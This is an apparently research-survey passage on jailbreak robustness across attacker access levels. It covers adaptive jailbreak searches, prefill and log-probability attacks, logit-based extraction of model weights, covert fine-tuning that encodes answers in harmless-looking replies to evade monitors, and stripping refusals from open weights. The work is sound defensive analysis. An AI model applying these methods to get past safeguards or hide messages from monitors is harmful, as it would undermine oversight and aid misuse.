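The standard is meant as a minimum. A system that fails it lacks protection that competitors already have in production, but a system that passes may still be insecure. It is much easier to show that a system fails than that it passes, because one universal jailbreak is enough, and the searches found hundreds for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The standard isn't yet an access-relative claim, because "readily discoverable" sets no budget and only the leaderboard's 75% threshold puts a number on "reliably". A developer could make it one by stating, for example, that an attacker who tests 100 random combinations from version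 1.0 has at most a 26% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. The leaderboard supports that claim for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 95% confidence, not accounting for errors by the judge.

### Prompts written for each request

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used adaptive attacks of the kind the leaderboard leaves out. The study began with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 and later added Fable 5.1. Its attackers saw only the text of each reply. An uncensored open-weight model wrote the prompts for 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, ranging from insults and medical advice to malware and child exploitation.

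The study compared four methods. In TAP, the attacking model writes several prompts, a scorer rates the replies, and the model builds on the prompts that got the best-rated replies, for up to three rounds. In PAIR, the attacking model keeps rewriting a prompt in response to refusals. PAP rewrites the request once, using a persuasion strategy such as an appeal to authority, and gets no feedback. H4RM3L applies six fixed disguises, such as a cipher. A reply counted as a success if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated it harmful.

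| Method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR (part of the request list) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| H4RM3L | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

Franco concludes that adaptive attacks decisively beat static ones. The evidence that they do better is convincing, but the table exaggerates the gap. One attempt with TAP is a search that can generate up to a dozen prompts in each later round, whereas one attempt with H4RM3L is a single prompt. Counted by request, the six disguises together broke at most 1.0% of the list for Opus 4.8, while TAP broke 8.5%.

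Adaptation may also contribute less than it gets credit for. About half of TAP's successes against the two Fable models came in the first round, when the attacking model had little or no feedback. Much of TAP's strength seems to come from writing several new prompts for each request, whereas the leaderboard's templates are fixed.

The leaderboard found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, but Franco collected 1,315 harmful replies from Opus 4.8 and 620 from Fable 5. The results are compatible because the harm predicates differ. Franco counts single forbidden outputs across many kinds of harm, and none of the four methods came close to the leaderboard's 75% threshold. Still, the leaderboard result for Opus 4.8 would mislead anyone worried about a patient attacker, because TAP succeeded on 11.4% of cybersecurity requests and PAIR on 18.5%. Against Fable 5, TAP succeeded on 0.6% of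 requests in the same category.

Part of Fable 5's lead comes from empty replies. Across the TAP and PAP attempts, it returned a non-empty reply only 56% of the time, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among TAP attempts that got a reply, the two models' success rates were almost equal, at 9.7% and 10.1%. Franco infers that Fable 5 is not much harder to break once it replies. For a claim about the whole system, the unadjusted success rate of 5.02% is the right number, because an attacker who receives an empty reply has failed. The rate among attempts that got a reply would matter if the attacker found a way around whatever produces the empty replies, or if Anthropic decided to relax it.

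The number of judges who must agree also has a large effect on these rates. The combined success rate of TAP and PAP against Fable 5 would be 4.45% if one judge's vote were enough and 0.82% if all five had to agree. Fable 5 remains the most robust of the three models under every voting rule.

Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded at a combined rate of 8.19%, compared with 2.72% for Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the difference. It is unlikely to account for all of it, because success with PAP rose about 18-fold while success with TAP less than doubled. An operator who upgrades from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 can't assume the older model's test results still apply.

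### Refusals that identify the safeguard, and banned accounts

An attacker can sometimes tell from a refusal which safeguard caused it. Timm and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to model APIs and counted how many were blocked. They could distinguish requests that the API blocked before the model ran from refusals that the model wrote itself, and any customer of the same APIs can do the same.

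| Model | Biological | Chemical | Cyber | Explosives | Radiological and nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81–100% | 0–3% | 81–94% | 6–11% | 3–20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97–100% | 0–3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 81–83% | 39% | 0% | 0% | 3–8% |

The ranges cover two sets of requests, one more technical than the other. Biology is the only domain where all four APIs blocked most requests, and the only one where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any model. This suggests that the filters protect Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro there, although the evaluators' poor record in biology could explain some of the result. Other defenses can also work, since GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreaks in chemistry either, where its API blocked almost nothing.

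Knowing which safeguard fired can help an attacker a lot. Suppose one disguise in ten gets past a filter, and one persuasive story in ten gets past the model's own refusals. If every failure returns the same message, the attacker must get both right at once, which takes 100 attempts on average. If the messages differ, the attacker can find a disguise that passes the filter, keep it, and then try different stories, which takes about 20 attempts. This works only if the attacker can change the story without spoiling the disguise. An operator can make it harder with little effort by returning the same message whichever safeguard fired.

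Operators can also act against the attacker's account. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists monitoring and access control as the two safeguards that developers apply at deployment, in addition to training the model. The leaderboard's cost estimates leave out account bans, which could easily become the attacker's main expense. Suppose each attempt succeeds 0.3% of the time and costs one cent. The first success takes about 333 attempts on average, which cost $3.33. If the operator closes an account after ten failed attempts and a new account costs $20, the attacker also needs about 33 accounts, which cost about $670.

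Banning attackers only works if their failed attempts are recognised as attacks. The decomposition attacks of Glukhov and colleagues raised so few flags that a ban after ten flags would hardly slow the attacker. Bans also do little against a technique that works the first time, like the public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Attackers behind the current public scores

The one-attempt break rates in Gray Swan's tracker cover both single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks. GPT-6.2 Astra had lower break rates than Gemini 4 Neon on both chemical and biological weapons, with 2.9% on the biological test. GPT-6.2 Sol's rates were 2.3% on the chemical test and 3.3% on the biological one. These rates are for an attacker who gets one attempt, so they can't be compared with the leaderboard's costs, which are for an attacker who searches until something works.

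Gray Swan gathers attacks through public contests, in which people adapt their prompts to anonymous models. The contest of November 16–27 drew 4,508 participants, who sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times. That is 2.8% of attempts, and the rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

About a quarter of participants, 1,179 people, broke anything. The average participant sent more than 1,200 messages. If everyone had sent that many, each with a 2.8% chance of success, almost everyone would have succeeded at least once. Effort or skill must have varied greatly, so the average success rate per message is a poor guide to what the best participants could do to a given model.

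Artificial Analysis assumes a different attacker for its Safety Index, launched on December 1, 2026. One of the index's five components tests whether refusals survive common adversarial techniques. The evaluators reach closed models through the developers' APIs, with whatever safeguards those include, but run open-weight models on their own machines without safety classifiers. This setup is fair to the extent that a real attacker could do the same. But an attacker who runs an open-weight model privately has the weights and can do more than send prompts, so the index probably understates how easily that attacker could misuse the model. The overall score also isn't an attack success rate, because it gives credit for answering harmless requests.

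All these scores can go out of date even if the model's name stays the same. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated runs of the same 542 biology prompts on models from ten developers. Most results barely changed between October 6 and November 5, but the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. A tester who attacks a model through an API should therefore record the date as well as the version, because the operator can change the safeguards without releasing a new model.

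## Attackers who can write the start of a reply or read token probabilities

Some services let customers write the first words of the model's reply or see the probability the model assigned to each token, neither of which a TEXT attacker can do. Companies introduced these features as ordinary tools for developers. For instance, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommends writing the start of a reply to skip preambles, get a fixed data format or keep a role-play character consistent.

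### The two oracles

The PREFILL oracle takes a conversation x and a sequence of k opening tokens, ŷ₁ to ŷₖ. Normally the model draws its first token from P(y₁ | x). With a prefill, as Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) set out in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, it draws its first new token from

P(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

and carries on from there. The model has no separate record of who wrote the opening, so it treats the attacker's words as its own.

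The PROBS oracle takes a conversation and returns the reply with some information about the probabilities behind it. The most informative version returns the logit of every token in the vocabulary. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, knew of no commercial service that did this. Services that returned any such information usually gave the log probabilities of the k most likely tokens, where k might be 5 or 20. A log probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so it is 0 for a probability of 1 and about −6.9 for a probability of 0.001.

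Some services also accept a logit bias, a number that the customer adds to the logit of a chosen token before the softmax. At temperature 1, token i with bias bᵢ then has log probability

log pᵢ = ℓᵢ + bᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ + bⱼ).

When Carlini and colleagues did their work, OpenAI allowed logit biases between −100 and 100 on up to 300 tokens. A bias of −100 practically bans a token and one of 100 practically forces it, so an attacker could steer the model, for example by banning the words that usually open a refusal. PROBS as defined here only lets the attacker read probabilities, so a claim about PROBS should state separately whether the attacker also has logit bias.

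### Why the first tokens matter

A model generates each token from those before it, so the probability of a harmful reply h to a request x is a product:

P(h | x) = P(first k tokens of h | x) · P(rest of h | x, first k tokens of h).

Safety training can make a model very unlikely to help with a harmful request by reducing only the chance that it begins a compliant reply. Suppose a model begins such a reply once in 10,000 tries, but then gives real help 60% of the time. A TEXT attacker who keeps repeating the request needs about 17,000 attempts on average. A PREFILL attacker needs fewer than two, because they write the opening themselves and face only the 60% chance.

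Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that the chat models of the time were close to this extreme. They took 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and compared the predictions of a safety-trained model with those of the same model before safety training, token by token. The predictions differed a great deal over the first few tokens and much less after that. They call this shallow safety alignment.

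The researchers then supplied the openings of the harmful answers as prefills. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, complied with none of the requests when asked directly. It produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer and 57.0% of the time when given the first forty, so most of the increase came from the first five tokens.

Choosing the start of a reply can also prevent harmful output. Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but the rate fell to 2.1% when Qi and colleagues made its replies start with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model already learns from internet text that instructions seldom follow an apology, so safety training only has to make the model start with one.

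Qi and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why training stops there. People who write example replies don't naturally write one that starts with bomb-making instructions and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, developers score replies the model generates. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so training has little chance to correct what follows one.

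### Prefill attacks on newer open-weight models

Struppek and colleagues ran the largest test of prefill attacks so far, in early 2026. They covered 50 open-weight models and 179 harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request, they prepared 23 kinds of opening in five versions each. They counted a reply as a success only if two automated judges both found that it gave strong, practical help.

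The attackers with and without prefill each got 115 attempts per request, which makes the comparison unusually fair. The table gives the share of requests on which at least one attempt worked, for several models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family. In the chat models, the attacker's text went at the start of the model's written reasoning.

| Model | Without prefill | With prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Base 8B, before chat training | 97.2% | 100% |
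| Qwen3 0.6B | 74.9% | 91.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.9% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 23.5% | 89.9% |

Prefill added almost nothing to the attack success rate against the base model, which had few refusals to skip, but added 66 percentage points against the model that refused most. Tests with and without prefill would therefore rank these models very differently. Struppek and colleagues also compared six large, recent models from Alibaba and four other developers. The attacks succeeded on close to 100% of requests for nearly all of them. Qwen3-Next Thinking resisted best, with a 75% attack success rate. Models with more parameters generally weren't more resistant.

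How often the attack works depends heavily on the wording of the opening. Across the same six models, a bland promise to help worked on 19.6% of requests on average, while an opening that imitated an internal system message worked on 73.7%. A developer who tested only the bland promise would badly underestimate what a PREFILL attacker can do.

Reasoning models write out their thinking before the final reply, so an attacker can insert text into the reasoning or skip it and start the reply. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b resisted text placed in its reasoning fairly well, and the 115 attempts broke only 25% of requests. When the attacker's text skipped the reasoning, they broke at least 99%, but the model's score on a mathematics test fell from 96.2% by between 10 and 54 points, depending on the opening. Struppek and colleagues then studied how the model normally begins its reasoning and wrote an opening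 to match. This single adaptive strategy broke 92.2% of requests and lowered the mathematics score by only 4.8 points. They report that it took little effort to design, so the 25% figure reflects the use of generic openings more than the model's resistance to attack.

Several other models wrote the harmful instructions in their reasoning and then refused in the final reply. Struppek and colleagues count these as successful attacks, which is right for an attacker who runs the model privately and can read everything it writes. On a service that hides the reasoning, the attack would fail because the same attacker would receive only the refusal.

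An attacker who runs an open-weight model also has WEIGHTS, and could alter the model instead of prefilling it. The study is still informative about that attacker because prefilling takes only a few lines of code and no training. It is also relevant to companies that host open-weight models for others. In the 2026 stress test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, testers wrote the start of replies through DeepSeek's own API, so DeepSeek was offering PREFILL to users who weren't running the model themselves.

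The success rates are somewhat uncertain because both judges were automated, nobody checked whether the instructions were correct, and most of the requests were general questions rather than specialised technical ones.

### Training a model to recover

The obvious remedy is to train the model on replies that have already begun harmfully, which ordinary training leaves out. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they started the reply with between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained the model to break off and refuse. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful.

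After this training, the success rate of five-token prefills fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and that of forty-token prefills from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's win rate in a comparison of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. On the same requests, attackers who only vary sampling settings such as temperature succeeded 11.3% of the time, down from 54.9%. These are large gains for 256 examples. But the prefills in both training and testing were the openings of harmful answers, and Struppek and colleagues later showed that results depend heavily on the kind of opening.

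*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) gets a similar effect from a staged training schedule. The paper measures how strongly training suppresses the tokens of known unsafe replies. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, average suppression across three models was 2.7 times as strong as with a standard method. According to the paper, this is why the models resist prefill attacks better.

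*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) relies on the operator instead. Partway through a reply, the operator inserts the special tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. The model's internal state at these tokens distinguishes harmful text from harmless text far more clearly than its state at ordinary tokens does, and the signal gets stronger as a harmful reply grows longer. Someone who runs the model privately can leave the extra tokens out.

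### Backtracking for Safety and its assumption

Discarding a whole reply is wasteful if only one sentence is harmful. In *BSAFE* ("backtracking for safety"), Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) train a model to go back and replace the harmful part. They add two special tokens to the vocabulary. After harmful text, whether written by the model or prefilled by an attacker, the model should produce the first special token, copy out the harmful passage, produce the second token, write a safe replacement, and then continue the reply. Training rewards the correction but not the harmful passage.

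Sel and colleagues used Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to generate 128,000 questions and answers for this purpose. They tested smaller models on the harmful requests and answers from Qi and colleagues. For Gemma 2 9B, prefill attacks succeeded 61.0% of the time against the ordinary chat model and 5.7% of the time against the version with backtracking. Scores on two mathematics tests barely changed.

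A second test used prefills that begin helpfully and turn toxic partway through. Attacks succeeded 52% of the time against the ordinary model, 45% against one trained to start over and 9% against one with backtracking. The test had only 100 examples, so the 95% confidence interval for the 9% figure runs from about 4% to 16%. The difference between 45% and 9% is still much too large to be due to chance.

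Sel and colleagues make the claim under an unusual threat model. The attacker knows the model's weights, how the defence works and what the special tokens are, but may not put those tokens in a prompt or change their logits. They call this a white-box setting, but it isn't WEIGHTS access as defined here, because someone who holds the weights can change the logits in any way, including to stop the first special token from ever appearing.

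That single change would disable the defence, because the model can only start a correction by producing the token. The paper doesn't report such a test. The ordinary chat model's 61.0% is a reasonable guess for the resulting success rate, though the extra training might leave some protection. For a model that anyone can download, then, the claim depends almost entirely on the ban. The ban is realistic on a hosted service, because the provider's software can strip special tokens from requests and refuse to adjust them.

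Even on a hosted service, the experiments don't test an attacker who knows the weights, because their prefills were fixed in advance and made no use of them. The threat model allows an attacker to try thousands of openings on a private copy, keep those after which the special token is unlikely, and send only these to the provider. The tests also took the model's most probable token at every step, so each prefill got effectively one attempt. The 5.7% therefore applies to an attacker with PREFILL, a single attempt per request and no knowledge of the defence, who is much weaker than the attacker in the threat model.

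Sel and colleagues also propose a separate special token for each policy, so that a customer could turn a protection up or down by adjusting the token's logit bias. A medical researcher, for example, might want fewer interruptions. If every customer had this control, attackers would have it too, which would contradict the paper's threat model. The provider would have to limit the control to vetted customers, and a safety claim about the system would have to exclude those customers.

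### Probabilities as a score to climb

An attacker with PROBS gets a measure of progress. Wang and colleagues describe a family of attacks that add a string S to a harmful request Q and search for the string that maximises

Pr(O | Q followed by S),

where O is a compliant opening. The simplest version changes a few tokens of S at random, asks for the new probability, keeps the change if the probability went up, and repeats. It needs no access to the weights. Attackers who have the weights can choose better changes by using gradients.

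Suppose a compliant opening has a one-in-a-million chance, and some change to the prompt doubles it. An attacker who can read the log probability sees the improvement at once as a rise of 0.69. An attacker who sees only text would have to count compliant openings, and would need about 12 million replies to each version of the prompt to distinguish the difference from chance. At a cent per reply, this comparison would cost $240,000, and a search usually needs many such comparisons.

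If the service lists only the 20 most likely tokens and the opening isn't among them, the attacker can't see its probability until luck or a logit bias brings it onto the list. A high score also doesn't guarantee a useful answer. Wang and colleagues note that a heavily optimised string can produce a reply that starts with agreement and then goes off topic. In that case the attacker has controlled only the first tokens of the reply, which are also the ones that shallow safety training mainly affects. They also note that many attacks of this family succeeded on fewer than half of requests against Llama 2 models.

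### What logits reveal about the model

Probabilities also carry information about the weights. In the last step of its computation, a language model turns an internal list of h numbers, g(p), into logits for a vocabulary of l tokens by multiplying it by a matrix:

ℓ(p) = W · g(p).

Here p is the prompt and W has l rows and h columns. The hidden size h is usually a few thousand, while l may be 100,000, so the vector of l logits always lies in a much smaller subspace of at most h dimensions.

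A toy model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden size of 2, and its logits are a, b and a + b. Three prompts might give (1, 2, 3), (4, 1, 5) and (2, 2, 4). The third number is always the sum of the first two, so all possible outputs lie on a plane. An observer who notices this learns that the hidden size is 2 without seeing inside the model.

Carlini and colleagues apply the same argument to real models. Put the logits for n prompts side by side in a matrix Q. Then Q = W · H, where the columns of H are the hidden lists for the n prompts. A product of matrices cannot have a higher rank (the number of independent directions in its columns) than either factor, so

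rank(Q) ≤ h.

Q has rank h if W and H both do, which is nearly always true once n is large enough. The attacker sends random prompts until new outputs stop adding directions, then counts the directions. Rounding errors make the count slightly inexact, so the attacker looks for a sharp drop in the size of the directions.

On open models, whose hidden size is known, the method was almost exact. It gave 2,047 for Pythia 1.4B, whose hidden size is 2,048, and the correct 8,192 for LLaMA 65B. For GPT-2 Small it gave 757 instead of 768, but Carlini and colleagues found that this model actually uses only 757 directions.

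From the same data, the attacker can also recover W, up to an unknown change of coordinates. For any invertible matrix G, replacing W by W · G and g(p) by G⁻¹ · g(p) leaves every logit unchanged, so the attacker cannot distinguish the original pair from the replacement using logits alone, however many queries they make.

Commercial services returned only a few log probabilities, but logit bias filled the gap. Suppose an attacker adds a bias B to an unlikely token i, which brings it onto the list beside a reference token r. In the formula for log pᵢ, the sum over the vocabulary is the same for both tokens, so it cancels:

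ℓᵢ − ℓᵣ = log pᵢ − log pᵣ − B.

With a list of five tokens, each query covers four new tokens and the reference token, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Estimating only the hidden size h takes far fewer queries, because slightly more than h tokens are enough.

Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They found the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200 and estimated that recovering its full matrix would cost under $2,000. OpenAI had approved the extraction and confirmed that it worked. In the same month, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) used the same limit on the logits to estimate the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for under $1,000.

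These attacks refute a claim that a model's weights stay secret from customers with PROBS and logit bias. They are much weaker evidence against a claim about harmful replies. In LLaMA 65B, the final matrix holds about 0.4% of the parameters, and an attacker who has it still can't run the model.

The leak can also help honest customers. Finlayson and colleagues show that full outputs can identify which model produced them and reveal some kinds of update, so a customer could use them to check that a provider is still serving the version named in a safety claim. Customers lose this check if the provider closes the interface to protect its weights.

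### Current provider interfaces

After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in 2024 to block it or make it more expensive. One way to do this is to stop a logit bias from affecting the reported probabilities, so that the subtraction above no longer works. OpenAI did not withdraw log probabilities altogether, and Wang and colleagues could still obtain 20 of them in 2025. That may be plenty for attackers who want a score to optimize, so a change that protected the weights did not necessarily stop attackers from getting past the model's refusals.

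Anthropic has gone further with prefill. Its older guide called it a "powerful technique", and a later version said that it didn't work with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before replying. Anthropic dropped prefill entirely with Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* lists prefill as returning an error on both models, as it already did on Fable 5.

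| Date | Provider | Interface |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 2024 | OpenAI | Top log probabilities, with logit bias on up to 300 tokens |
| 2024 | OpenAI and Google | Changes to hinder extraction of the final layer |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Log probabilities for up to 20 tokens |
| February 5, 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 launches without prefill |
| 2026 | DeepSeek | Official API accepts prefill for DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
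| October 7, 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 can reject prefill and custom sampling settings |

Anthropic's API still supports prefill for some models. The API reference defines it and says that models without support return an error. "Robust to attackers with API access" therefore means different things for different Claude models, and the OpenAI entries may not hold for every OpenAI model either. Access can also depend on the cloud platform. Anthropic's November 2026 notes describe an older tool for controlling a computer that Claude Fable 5.2 accepts only on Amazon Bedrock.

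Removing an interface can make a safety claim true without changing the model. Because Fable 5 rejects prefills, FAR.AI's tests of it in July 2026 missed no prefill attack that an ordinary customer could have made. The same tests on a service that accepts prefills would have left out some of the strongest attacks. But the protection lasts only as long as the provider controls the interface. If the weights leaked, PREFILL would be possible again, and a developer who had stopped testing for it wouldn't know how well the model's refusals would withstand it.

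An interface can differ between two customers of the same model. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check on the encrypted records of Claude's reasoning that customers send back with each new message. A user could edit the conversation before such a record to get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it, which helps competitors train copies. The API now rejects edited conversations that contain these records, unless the customer agrees to have the records removed. On Claude Fable 5.1, the check applies only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, while on Fable 5.2, released on November 9, it applies to everyone. A claim that customers can't extract Fable 5.1's reasoning in this way is false for older accounts, so an attacker with a new account has a reason to buy an older one.

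## Attackers who can fine-tune the model or hold its weights

Several companies have sold fine-tuning as a service, which lets a customer such as a hospital teach a model its own report format. An attacker who uses such a service has TUNE access. An attacker with WEIGHTS access can also train the model, but on private hardware, where nobody else sees the training data, the altered model or its output.

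A provider has several chances to stop a TUNE attacker and loses all of them once the attacker has the weights.

| Provider's measure | Against TUNE | Against WEIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| Screen the training data | Possible before training starts | The attacker shows the data to nobody |
| Test the tuned model | Possible before the customer can use it | The provider never sees the model |
| Filter prompts and replies | The filters keep running around the tuned copy | The attacker leaves the filters out |
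| Close the account or withdraw the model | Possible at any time | Nobody can recall a downloaded copy |

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which introduces software for testing open-weight models under attack, makes the same points about access rules and filters.

### Fine-tuning through a provider

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service, made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction. A likely reason is that safety alignment is shallow, mostly affecting how a response opens, as Qi and colleagues described a year later. A few examples with different openings may be enough to undo it.

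The same paper found that fine-tuning on ordinary datasets with nothing harmful in them also weakened refusals, though less. A shop that tunes a model to answer questions about its products may therefore unintentionally end up with a copy that refuses less than the original, and the shop's visitors can then attack that copy with only TEXT. The tuned copy is a new system version, so a refusal rate measured on the original model is weak evidence about it.

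Providers responded by screening. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI rejects a dataset if too many of its examples violate the company's policies, and that providers may also put content filters around the tuned model. Ten openly harmful examples would probably fail the dataset screen today.

Attackers can respond by disguising the data. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues taught a model a cipher using harmless text and then trained it on harmful examples written in the cipher. A screen for harmful text finds none, but it can still flag the text as strange. In their tests, an automated overseer rated 91.1% of the enciphered exchanges "unclear" instead of good. A cautious provider could reject any training data it can't read.

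### Why screening one example at a time is not enough

Davies and colleagues asked whether an attack could avoid looking either harmful or strange. They argue that "pointwise" monitors, which judge each training example or conversation by itself, cannot be sufficient. The argument assumes that the provider allows harmless requests involving harmful text, such as requests to translate or classify it, and that the model's harmless replies vary in some consistent way, for example in their wording.

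The attacker gives each variant a secret meaning and trains the model to choose the variant that encodes the answer to a forbidden question. Each exchange then looks like one an honest customer could have had with the original model.

A simplified calculation shows why the monitor fails. Suppose the model words a harmless reply in four equally common ways, and the attacker secretly assigns one wording to each option of a multiple-choice question. If the monitor doesn't know the assignment, every wording is equally likely on any single exchange, whether or not there is an attack. Any rule for flagging single exchanges will therefore flag honest customers as often as it flags the attacker.

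The evidence is a pattern across exchanges, in which the same answer always gets the same wording. There are 24 ways to assign four wordings to four answers. If ten exchanges cover all four answers, the chance that honest replies fit one of these assignments is 24/4¹⁰, or about 1 in 44,000. A provider who knew the right answers and suspected the wording could easily spot the attack. In practice, the provider must first guess which feature of the replies carries the message, and the attacker can make the pattern harder to detect by using several wordings for each answer. Davies and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini to use as many as nine wordings per answer, with only a small loss of accuracy.

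For their main experiments, they wrote harmful multiple-choice questions about improvised explosives and copyright violation. They trained two OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning API on 345 questions, each in three versions with the options reordered, or 1,035 examples in total. They also built two monitors to read each conversation with the tuned model, one looking for violations of OpenAI's published rules and the other for anything suspicious. The table shows how often GPT-4o correctly answered 61 new explosives questions without being blocked.

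| Attack | No monitor | Both monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Answer encoded in the wording of a harmless reply | 98.4% | 96.7% |
| Answer encoded in a choice among equally valid replies | 98.4% | 82.0% |
| Halawi and colleagues' hidden-word method | 90.2% | 34.4% |
| Halawi and colleagues' cipher | 62.3% | 16.4% |

The cipher falls below the 25% that blind guessing would give because a blocked reply counts as a failure. OpenAI's screening flagged the explosives questions prepared for the hidden-word method, so Davies and colleagues had to train that attack on the copyright questions alone.

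Stricter screening of the training data would not have solved the problem. In a further experiment, Davies and colleagues trained the model only on harmless common-sense questions. The version that encoded its answers in which valid reply it chose still scored 78.7% on the explosives questions with both monitors running.

However, each reply gives the attacker at most two bits of information, because it is a choice among four options. The models could probably already answer the questions, since Davies and colleagues kept only those on which several models agreed. They suspect that the training only taught the model a new way to express what it had already worked out. They describe how the method could spell out a free-form answer one letter at a time, but didn't test this. A 500-letter answer would take 500 queries, which a script could easily send.

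Davies and colleagues don't consider their attack the most practical one. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) combined fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts and reported that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then complied fully with requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks. Such replies are much more useful to an attacker than a string of multiple-choice answers, but a provider has a better chance of detecting the attack because the replies themselves are harmful.

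The argument about pointwise monitors does not rule out other defenses, such as comparing many examples from one account or testing each tuned copy before serving it. Tests that use plainly worded harmful requests could miss a hidden code, because the copy might still refuse those requests. A more dependable option is to offer fine-tuning only to vetted customers, or not to offer it for the most capable models. This takes TUNE away from most attackers, as Anthropic took away PREFILL. If a provider keeps fine-tuning open, a claim about TUNE should state how many fine-tuning jobs and examples the attacker gets, and which filters stay on afterwards.

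### Refusals when the attacker has the weights

An attacker who holds the weights has no monitor to evade and can train the refusals away. OpenAI tried this on its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, before releasing it in August 2025. It used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0% with little adjustment to the training settings, and the model kept its abilities on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

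Most attackers don't even need to do this much. People regularly publish "uncensored" versions of popular open models, and Franco used one to write the prompts in his tests of Claude. Once one person has removed a model's refusals and posted the result, anyone else can download it. A bound on the attacker's budget should therefore reflect the easiest route available to the public, which may take almost no resources within days of a release.

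"The model refuses 99% of harmful requests" is thus an almost empty claim about an open-weight model. A more useful claim concerns what the best altered version can do and how much it costs to make:

*Starting from the weights of version S, no attacker with budget b can produce a system that scores above s on capability test T.*

This claim is relative to the attacker's access and defines harm in terms of a capability. It appears in the literature under several names, and other wordings are possible. The claim can be true because the attacker lacks the resources to recover the capability or, if the model never had it, to teach it. No safeguard can make obtaining the capability harder than building an equally capable model some other way. Developers of closed models have reason to make the same measurement, since anyone who stole the weights could remove the refusals just as easily.

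### Training a model to resist tampering

One way to raise the cost is to attack the model during training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a method, known as TAR. In each round, the software simulates a fine-tuning attack on the current model, measures how far the attack succeeded, and changes the original parameters so that the same attack would succeed less. A second term in the objective preserves ordinary abilities. In simplified form, training looks for parameters θ that minimise

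E[ L_attack(a(θ)) ] + c · L_retain(θ).

Here a(θ) is the model after a simulated attack a, and E is the average over the attacks the developers chose to simulate. L_attack is high when the attack has restored the harmful behaviour, L_retain is high when the model has lost useful abilities, and c sets the balance between the two terms.

Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR to restrict knowledge about weapons and to preserve refusals. They concluded that it was the first method to remain robust under the red-teaming they considered, which included fine-tuning runs of hundreds of steps. But a security claim has to hold against the best attack within the attacker's budget. TAR's training objective averages over attacks that the defender picked, so it gives no guarantee against an attack unlike those.

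Later in 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined TAR and another defence of this kind in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that small changes to the attack, such as different training settings or a different random seed (the number that determines, for example, the order of the training examples), could defeat a defence that had looked durable. They concluded that such defences are very difficult even to evaluate and that published tests can easily make them look stronger than they are.

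Sensitivity to the random seed is especially damaging because the attacker needs no insight to exploit it. If a fine-tuning run restores the harmful behaviour 20% of the time, an attacker who makes ten independent runs has about an 89% chance that at least one works. The attacker can do this privately and keep the best result. An evaluation should therefore report the worst result over many runs, since the average only reflects what an attacker can expect from a single run.

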